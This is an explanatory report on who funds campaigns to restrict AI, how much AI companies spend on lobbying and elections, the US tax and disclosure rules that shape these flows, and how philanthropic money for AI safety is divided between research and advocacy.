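# Who funds campaigns to restrict AI, what industry spends against them, and whether opposing a technology can pay

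## What is being funded, and how does money reach AI policy?

Campaigns to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) are organised efforts to put binding limits on how companies build or use it. An early landmark in the United States came in 2023, when more than a thousand scientists and industry figures called on AI labs to pause for at least six months. By 2026 the campaigns had lobbyists, large donors and election committees. Companies that build AI also spend money to influence AI policy, much of it to oppose new rules, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays for a campaign in favour of some. Others who fund or staff the push for restriction include philanthropists, employees of AI companies, unions, copyright holders, and people who live near planned data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on.

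How much funding each side appears to have depends on what one counts. Headline totals rarely show what the recipients want from lawmakers or which legal channel the money went through, and both details can change the estimate considerably.

### From voluntary standards to a ban

Some proposals that news stories describe as "reining in AI" would restrict nothing. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The progressive news site Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore them.

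Safeguards go a step further, setting binding rules on testing, transparency, liability and oversight while letting development continue. In September 2026, when heads of leading AI companies were talking about a pause, the digital rights group Fight for the Future called instead for strict regulation that would prevent future harm and hold companies accountable for the harm they had already done (*Statement*, 2026). The group's director didn't trust the executives' motives but thought the public should believe them about the danger.

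Data-center moratoria are hard to place on this scale because they stop construction but not research, and many supporters care more about the local environment and their quality of life than about what the computers do. They have also moved through legislatures faster than most other demands. Bernard (2026), who tracks data-center bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, counted almost 400 new ones in statehouses and Congress over twelve months in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*. Only about 11% of the bills before the 2026 legislatures offered or raised incentives to build, compared with 32% in the set from a year earlier. New York went furthest, with a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July 2026. Industry advocates feared that it would embolden Democrats elsewhere, according to Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.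 The state's own legislators wanted stricter rules, and by early December a bill to make stringent ones permanent was on its way to the governor, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. Some US House Democrats called for a nationwide moratorium in November, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

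Other demands would slow or stop AI itself. Team Human's online petition, *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety is delivering it to lawmakers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law to slow advanced AI. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think the law would still allow dangerous progress.

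The strongest demand before Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the sponsors' summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process running, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" is a low bar, since superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability, and on a strict reading the ban might cover systems close to those already on sale. According to an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils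 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill has long odds in a Republican Congress, and its supporters include current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Groups at different points on this scale often sign the same documents. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a Christian leaders' congress and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, along with that of Pause AI, which calls for a pause in AI development. Appearing on the same list doesn't mean that the teachers' union is paying for the campaign for a pause.

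Among campaigns to restrict AI, the large political sums that are visible mostly go to groups that want safeguards. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, a guide from February 2026, mapped the main election networks. Leading the Future, which gets money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants rapid development and lighter regulation. Meta has its own committees to fight state AI bills. The rival on the list, Public First Action, campaigns for safety, transparency and stronger oversight, and had reportedly raised nearly $50 million, $20 million of it from Anthropic. Axios listed no network that was seeking a pause or a ban. The guide covers elections and leaves out most philanthropy, so it can't show how money is split across the whole field. Official filings can't show this either, because they don't sort money by what groups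 demand, so one has to go by what each group says it wants. Adding Public First's budget to that of a campaign for a ban, to get a total for "money against AI", would combine donors who want testing rules with donors who want the companies to stop.

### Lobbyists and trade associations

Direct lobbying produces the most regular public records. Under federal law, a lobbyist is someone who contacts covered officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A company with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a hired firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, gives these figures and explains that quarterly reports include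 the issues and bills, the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, and a single spending total rounded to the nearest $10,000.

That total includes payments to outside firms, the part of trade-association dues that pays for lobbying, and the cost of a chief executive's trip to see an official, even if the executive lobbies too rarely to register. But under the standard method, a company that hires an agency to run advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives must count the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees, which may be the larger part. Companies may instead report by the tax code's definitions, which require them to include spending on state lobbying and on appeals to the public. As a result, two companies that do the same things can report quite different totals.

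Trade associations pool money from many companies and lobby on their behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, they may lobby without limit and may also take part in election campaigns, as long as that isn't their main activity. The same is true of unions.

### Charities, 501(c)(4) groups and foundations

Much of the money for restricting AI starts in charities, which face the tightest legal limits on using it for politics. A 501(c)(3) charity, named for a section of the tax code, may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only a little. Most can choose to have their lobbying measured on a sliding scale, which the IRS, the federal tax agency, lays out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission, and the rate falls in steps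 to 5% on further spending. A charity that spends $10 million a year may put $650,000 into lobbying. The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million at $17 million in spending. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption.

A 501(c)(4) group, or social welfare organisation, has no such limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its primary activity. It may also do election work, provided that isn't its primary activity, but it may owe tax on what it spends there. It generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group, and so is Build American AI, which Axios linked to Leading the Future.

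Private foundations, which typically hold the endowment of one family or company, could in principle fund such groups. Most avoid it, largely because of the tax rules. Foundations can't use the sliding scale. Section 4945 of the tax code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4945 Taxes on taxable expenditures*, puts a 20% tax on whatever a foundation spends on a forbidden purpose, plus a 5% tax on any manager who knowingly agreed to the spending. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying and election work first among the forbidden purposes.

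A grant to a 501(c)(4) group falls under the same tax unless the foundation takes on what the law calls expenditure responsibility. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must look into the group before it pays, collect full reports afterwards and pass the details to the IRS. The grantee must promise in writing not to use any of the money to influence legislation or elections. When one foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline, the IRS still ruled that the grant was taxable. Even if a foundation follows every step, its grant can't pay for lobbying, which is usually the reason for having a 501(c)(4) group.

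Foundations can fund research much more easily than lobbying because the IRS doesn't count nonpartisan analysis, study and research as lobbying. A foundation can pay a university or think tank to study how a licensing system for AI might work, but not to ask a senator to vote for one. This probably explains some of AI philanthropy's tilt towards research, though donors may also simply prefer research.

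### Super PACs and advertising

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat candidates, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed companies and unions to spend independently on elections and a lower court struck down the limits on contributions to committees that only spend independently. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the nonprofit's name, not its donors. Both sides in the AI contest have 501(c)(4) groups alongside their super PACs, and each accuses the other of hiding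 donors.

The disclosure rules for an advertisement depend on its wording and date. An advertisement that tells people to vote for or against a named candidate is an independent expenditure, and the FEC's *Other filers* explains that even organisations that aren't political committees may have to report it. Sponsors must also report advertisements that merely mention a candidate shortly before an election. Advertisements that run when no election is near and ask viewers to ring Congress about preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws, fit neither category. Under the standard method, the sponsor's lobbying total also excludes the airtime. A great deal of persuasion about AI can therefore be missing from every federal count.

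### What a gift costs the giver

Donors to charities get a tax deduction and donors to 501(c)(4) groups don't. New rules that took effect in 2026 made the difference smaller.

Individuals can now deduct only the part of their yearly charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of income, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains. A donor with $5 million of income who gives $1 million in cash to a charity therefore cannot deduct the first $25,000, which leaves $975,000. A second rule, in the U.S. Code's *Overall limitation on itemized deductions*, applies to people in the top tax bracket, where the rate is 37%. It reduces their deductions by 2/37 of either the deductions or the income above the start of that bracket, whichever is smaller. For this donor the deductions are smaller, so the donor loses about $52,703 and can deduct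 $922,297. At 37% that saves $341,250 in tax, the same as deducting $975,000 at 35%.

The charitable gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, while a $1 million gift to a 501(c)(4) group costs the full $1 million. For the same after-tax cost, the donor can give $1 to a lobbying group or about $1.52 to a charity. Under the 2025 rules the charitable gift would have cost $630,000, so the change narrowed the gap by $28,750. If the same donor gives $25,000 or less in a year, none of it is now deductible, so the two kinds of gift cost the same. These figures exclude state taxes and apply to cash gifts. Different rules apply to shares that have risen in value, which matters for people whose wealth is in AI companies.

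Companies can't deduct lobbying either. The IRS's *Nondeductible lobbying and political expenditures* excludes the cost of influencing legislation, taking part in campaigns, and trying to sway the general public on elections or legislative matters. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, an ordinary business expense of $1 million costs a profitable company $790,000 after tax, while $1 million of lobbying costs it the full $1 million. Routing the money through a trade association doesn't help, because the association must either tell members which part of their dues they can't deduct or pay a "proxy tax" instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deductibility of Corporate Campaign Expenditures*. Federal tax law thus denies a deduction for both an AI company's lobbying and a critic's gift to a 501(c)(4) group, while subsidizing charitable work whichever side funds it.

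### Where totals go wrong

News reports often treat announced money as money spent. In early 2026, Leading the Future's filings showed that it raised $50.1 million during 2025, while the network was announcing more than $125 million. The announcement covered a longer period, so both figures may well be right, but neither measures what the network had spent. Axios reported both a $75 million goal for Public First Action and the nearly $50 million it had reportedly raised. Comparing one side's goal with the other side's filings can give a misleading ratio.

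Another error is counting the same money more than once when adding up the totals of linked groups. Suppose a 501(c)(4) group raises $20 million and passes $10 million to its super PAC, which spends $8 million on advertisements. Adding the three figures gives $38 million, although donors gave only $20 million. The real networks are structured this way. Leading the Future had two offshoots with about $5 million each in the bank, and if the parent committee supplied that cash, it was already in the parent's receipts. Lobbying fees can also be counted twice, since a hired firm reports its fee as income and the client reports the same fee as an expense. So can dues, which may appear in both the member company's total and the association's.

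Counting a company's entire lobbying total as AI spending is probably the error that inflates industry figures most. A large technology company may lobby on taxes, tariffs, privacy, government contracts and AI in the same quarter. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require it to list those issues in its quarterly report, but it can report a single total without dividing the money among them. Adding up the totals of every company that mentioned AI therefore gives only an upper bound on those companies' reported AI lobbying, which can be far above the actual amount. Counting whole budgets would also overstate spending on the other side, since a teachers' union that signs a declaration on AI still spends most of its budget on teachers.

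## How much does the AI industry spend on lobbying and persuasion?

Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $77 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That covers everything they lobbied on, from taxes to children's safety online, so they spent less on AI alone, perhaps much less. Three nonprofits that lobby about the dangers of AI probably spent about $0.7 million in total. The seven companies therefore spent about a hundred times as much as the nonprofits, though Anthropic and OpenAI, the two whose main business is building AI models, together spent at most ten times as much.

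### The federal record

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It has spent somewhat less since. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta disclosed $7.1 million for the first quarter of 2026, nearly $6 million for the second, and $5.9 million for the third, when it still spent more than any other big technology firm.

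Federal lobbying on all subjects, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 | Some subjects it has lobbied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 | AI, privacy, encryption, children's online safety |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | AI, taxes, satellites, music licensing |
| Alphabet | 13.1 | 5.3 | AI, online advertising, copyright, chips |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 3.0 | AI in education, tax, patents, cloud computing |
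| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 | Export controls on chips |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 | Export controls, military procurement, AI standards |
| OpenAI | at most 3.6 | 1.2 | Copyright, cybersecurity, infrastructure |

OpenAI's 2025 figure is an upper limit worked out from its quarterly reports. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and a record $1 million in early 2026, so it can't have spent much more than $1 million in any of the later quarters of 2025.

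Published figures for Google's lobbying spending differ by millions of dollars because some cover only Google itself and others cover its parent, Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported $2.9 million for Google, while Fortune (2026) reported $4.13 million for Alphabet.

The largest companies' budgets have grown slowly, if at all. Meta spent $5.8 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025), and only about 3% more a year later. The AI labs started with much smaller budgets, but their spending has grown quickly. Anthropic went from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. In the first half of 2026 it spent more than $3.5 million, above its $3.1 million for all of 2025, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI nearly doubled its first-half spending, to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent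 about as much as in earlier years, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Spending kept growing in the third quarter, though sources differ on the amount. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 review by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gave almost $6 million for the same companies and quarter.

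The most likely reason is that POGO double-counted, adding hired firms' fees to company totals that already include them. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million, and double counting would produce a gap of this kind. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a compilation of the official filings, avoids the problem by using either an organisation's own total or the sum its hired firms declared, whichever is larger. This gives $5.33 billion for all US federal lobbying in 2025, while adding the two together would give $6.16 billion. If POGO made the mistake, $6 million is closer to what the three companies spent in the third quarter. The growth rates could then be wrong too, but spending certainly rose.

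Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists paid by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. The total was 307 in the previous quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Many of these lobbyists work for outside firms with other clients, and they may spend little of their time on AI.

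Issue One also reports a headline total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, covering 11 companies and their main trade associations. This is a poor measure of AI lobbying because it includes Snap, X and TikTok's owners, whose main concerns are not AI, and apparently omits Amazon. The second-quarter amounts that Issue One lists are too large for the total to also include Amazon's $4.4 million.

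### What the $130 million figure measures

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, which is the most quoted number for AI lobbying. They received a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier.

Bloomberg Government searched lobbying firms' reports for a list of keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. These reports, like companies' own, don't divide the money by subject, so if a client pays a firm $60,000 in a quarter to lobby on taxes, trade and one AI bill, all $60,000 goes into the total. The keywords are also broad and include "robotics", "self-driving", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". The total is therefore an upper bound on what these firms earned from AI work, and the true amount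 could be far lower.

The figure leaves out companies' own staff, so total spending on AI lobbying could be higher. A company that employs its lobbyists directly, as the largest ones do for much of their work, is counted only through the outside firms it hires. The figure also leaves out advisers who don't register as lobbyists for a client. For example, the defense company TurbineOne pays Forbes Tate for help with its AI messaging, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it, so those fees aren't counted.

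Some of this money also comes from outside the AI industry. Some clients want restrictions on AI companies, including the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Others are neither AI developers nor their critics. Defense contractors, for example, have added AI to lobbying they were already doing, according to Truthout's report on an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls mentioned AI in connection with unmanned vessels.

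A later number doesn't fit the same series. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than $53 million in AI-related revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record at the end of that year. The method or the keywords must have changed, so charting the two numbers together would show a jump that didn't happen.

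Counting lobbyists, like counting fees, doesn't separate work on AI from work on other issues. *Generative Influence*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists in 2025 did at least some of their work on AI. Most of them work for corporate interests that want to shape federal policy or block state rules, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). A hospital lobbyist who raised AI once would count as much as someone who works on nothing else. The finding is therefore better evidence of how many industries now care about AI rules than of how much lobbying they do on them.

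### The ratio to safety groups

OpenSecrets found that groups working on AI governance typically report spending in the low six figures or less on lobbying, while large firms report millions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, spent roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025. The AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) group concerned with uncontrolled superintelligence, reported $130,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. A lobbying report posted by Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that supports AI safeguards, lists $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). If Encode spent the same in every quarter and the AI Policy Network's four filings cover one year, the three groups spent about $0.7 million a year.

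The seven companies spent $77 million on lobbying, about 110 times as much as the safety groups. That total covers all the companies' lobbying, including Meta's on encryption and Amazon's on satellites, while the safety groups lobby on little except AI. Anthropic and OpenAI alone spent at most $6.7 million, or about 10 times as much as the safety groups. The ratio would be similar, at 11 to 1, if a tenth of the seven companies' lobbying spending concerned AI, but nobody outside the companies knows the real share.

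Both ratios are sensitive to small additions because their denominator is small. They leave out Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies for safeguards, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence and now has a Washington office. Counting another $1 million a year in spending by such groups would cut the broad ratio to about 45 to 1 and the narrow one to 4 to 1.

Anthropic also complicates the narrow count because it supports some of the rules that safety groups want. Adding all of its $3.1 million to the safety groups' spending would bring their side to about $3.8 million, against at most $3.6 million for OpenAI. That would overstate the safety side's total, since much of Anthropic's lobbying is about its own business.

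### What the companies ask for

Lobbying reports list bills and subjects but seldom the lobbyist's position on them. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven lobbyists, who contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Some of the subjects sound like safeguards, such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Others are plainly commercial: energy infrastructure, AI in health care, and the military procurement rules at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. The company's main lobbying topics that quarter were export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

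A second *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter, which matches the AI Policy Network's description of its work, also names seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. The lobbyists sought federal money for research on aligning and controlling AI, along with a legal basis and funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Five of the bills listed in the report also appear in Anthropic's, including two export bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The overlap doesn't prove that the two organisations agree, because supporters and opponents of a bill list it in the same way.

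AI companies disagree most clearly about export controls. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied on changes to the rules in early 2026. In public, Nvidia, which sells chips, has opposed tight limits on sales to China, while Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, has supported them. Each company's position suits its business, although Anthropic also gives national security as a reason. A single total for "industry lobbying" therefore hides that some of the money supports opposing efforts.

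Major AI companies and the Trump administration favour a single federal standard over separate state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. In 2025 the president's allies in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but lawmakers removed the provision at the last minute. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

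The companies disagree about what should replace state laws. Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, has fought attempts to preempt state laws. But Brad Carson, who speaks for the group, said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive approach, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A company that supports "a federal standard" may therefore want either strict national rules or hardly any rules.

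Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is close to true of total lobbying budgets, but it isn't literally true, because Anthropic supports Public First Action. POGO also points out that some companies favour more oversight.

### Trade associations, research grants and Brussels

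Technology trade associations add relatively little to federal lobbying spending. TechNet, which represents technology companies, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice, which often opposes state regulation of the internet, spent $60,000. The Data Center Coalition's spending has grown faster, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 a year later, as local opposition to data centers spread. The US Chamber of Commerce, a much larger association that lobbies for business in general, has reported $1.4 billion of lobbying across all the years in LegiList's data, more than any other organisation, but its reports don't show how much of that went to any one subject.

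Companies also pay for research, which lobbying reports don't cover. In March 2025, OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a $50 million programme of research grants, computing funds and access to its models for 15 universities and other institutions. That is at least 13 times what it spent on federal lobbying that year, though part of it consists of the company's own services and most of it presumably pays for ordinary science. Such grants may affect policy if researchers who depend on a company's money or models become less willing to criticise it. The total that companies give to think tanks and universities is unknown. Corporate foundations have to list their grants on public tax returns, but a company that gives directly doesn't have to publish a list.

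The nearest EU equivalent to the US totals comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors business lobbying. In October 2025 it estimated that technology companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year to influence EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta was again the biggest spender, at about €10 million. The estimate is based on what organisations declare in the EU's transparency register. Like the US totals, it doesn't separate AI from other subjects, such as competition law and online advertising.

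Safety groups have begun to register in Europe as well. ControlAI joined the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) in January 2026 and reported spending zero euros on lobbying there in 2025. That figure is unsurprising for the year before the group registered, and it is little indication of what ControlAI has spent since.

### How small these sums are for a large company

Meta had the largest corporate lobbying budget in the United States in 2025, equal to about 0.013% of its roughly $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia, which had more than $200 billion in revenue in its last full financial year, spent less than 0.0025% of it on lobbying.

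Suppose a new rule would cost Meta 0.1% of its revenue, or $200 million a year, for five years. The company's entire 2025 lobbying budget would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that rule by about three percentage points. In practice, the same budget covers dozens of rules at once. Companies can recover lobbying spending through profits if it succeeds, whereas the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has to raise all its money from donors, who get none of it back.

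Large firms could therefore spend many times more on lobbying if they thought it would help, and some of their money already goes elsewhere. AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave over $180 million to election groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, including Anthropic's money, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Technology executives also gave millions towards President Trump's new East Wing. The administration appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to its AI advisory council, where they can advise on federal policy without adding to their companies' lobbying totals.

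## Which philanthropists pay for campaigns to restrict AI?

A few donors with technology fortunes give most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. Only a small part of it visibly goes to campaigns to restrict AI. The largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, are on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical research, security and training new people. PauseAI, which organises protests for a worldwide pause, has spent less than $600,000 since it started in 2023.

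### The main donors

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, the source of most of the couple's wealth, and was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which picks grants for them and increasingly for other donors. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people and starting new organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

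Coefficient is in a hurry partly because it thinks extremely capable AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well when it arrives.

These are commitments, which Coefficient may pay out over several years. For example, it announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, a third of that total. Grantees will probably receive well under $1 billion in 2026.

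Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. He tied a five-year giving pledge to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, and the pledge committed him to at least $42 million in 2024. His donations funded $51 million in grants that year, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). He openly favours restricting AI, and his stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches.

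Much of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Panel members estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each member. Software combines these numbers into proposed grants, which he can adjust. The totals in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* come to about $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives nearly $35 million for 2025. SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $6 million to $12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Its spending has shown no clear upward trend since 2023, while Coefficient's has multiplied.

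The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, owes its size to Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 Buterin gave it a huge holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI's revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI didn't keep all of it; its *2023 financial statement* records $372.7 million in grants to other charities in 2022.

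Part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, according to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Finances*. A sister organisation, the Lightcone Foundation, seems to hold it, and the foundation's board includes FLI's executive director. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $45.2 million from the foundation and attribute 99% of FLI's revenue to one donor. FLI therefore appears to rely on money it raised in 2021.

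The Future of Life Institute (FLI) increased its spending from $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Of that $46.2 million, $26.7 million went to other charities and $5.8 million to media and outreach. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists grants for a faith-based initiative in Utah, a "pro-family" AI project, online videos about AI risk and a fellowship for people starting policy careers in Europe. In February 2026 FLI launched its own campaign for AI regulation, which could cost up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026).

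Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so the money it directs comes from more than one fortune. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and was probably on course for several hundred million in 2026. It doesn't publish most of its grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for advocacy.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations, draws partly on much older fortunes. Its members, which include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations, have together promised $500 million over five years. They say they are concerned about AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. That may lead them to fund groups that want safeguards, but the coalition isn't calling for a pause. Packard also makes small grants on catastrophic risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*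 lists $450,000 over two years for international meetings of scientists on reducing the dangers of AI.

### How much reaches advocacy

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend. Grants for policy research are smaller but still run to millions. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that Coefficient gave the think tank $11.5 million over two years. Groups that lobby or campaign usually receive much less. One recent exception is Moskovitz's $10 million gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

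| Work | Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Resolution | Coefficient | $160 million |
| Technical research | Redwood Research | Coefficient | Over $70 million over two years |
| Public data on AI | Epoch AI | Coefficient | $68 million over three years |
| Policy research | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Coefficient | $11.5 million over two years |
| Field-building | New institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety | Coefficient | $10 million to start |
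| Lobbying for safeguards | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Tallinn, through SFF | $0.8 million |
| Lobbying for safeguards | Encode | Tallinn, through SFF | $0.5 million |
| Case for a halt | MIRI | Moskovitz | $10 million |
| Case for a halt | MIRI | Tallinn, through SFF | $1.6 million |

Tallinn's 2025 round is the easiest to break down because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the amount of each of its nearly 90 grants, which total $34.3 million. Four of the recipients mainly lobby or campaign for safeguards: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Secure AI Project, which works on state bills, and the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls. Together they got $3.3 million, or about 10% of the total. Adding MIRI brings the share to 14%. A looser definition that also includes groups that mostly inform the public about dangerous AI (Palisade Research, the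 AI Futures Project, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Center for Humane Technology and CivAI) brings it to about 29%. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI aren't on the list.

Tallinn probably gives an unusually large share to advocacy. Coefficient's technical and field-building commitments, SFF's round and FLI's entire spending totaled about $432 million in 2025. The identifiable advocacy in that total was SFF's $4.9 million, including MIRI, and FLI's $5.8 million for media and outreach, which together make up 2.5%. Some of FLI's grants to other charities also pay for public campaigns, but counting all of them as advocacy would raise the share only to about 9%.

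This figure is still rough because Coefficient's total seems to leave out its AI policy grants, and donors don't always publicise political gifts. Guesses by people in the field in 2025 ranged from 1% to 15%, with 2.5% as the most likely value.

### Why donors prefer research

The law explains some of the gap. It caps a large charity's lobbying at $1 million, about 2% of FLI's 2025 budget, and sets tighter limits for private foundations. Many rich people also keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. These accounts are convenient for funding research, and Epoch AI lists three gifts from them, including $600,000 from Tallinn. But donors can't use most of these accounts to fund 501(c)(4) lobbying groups.

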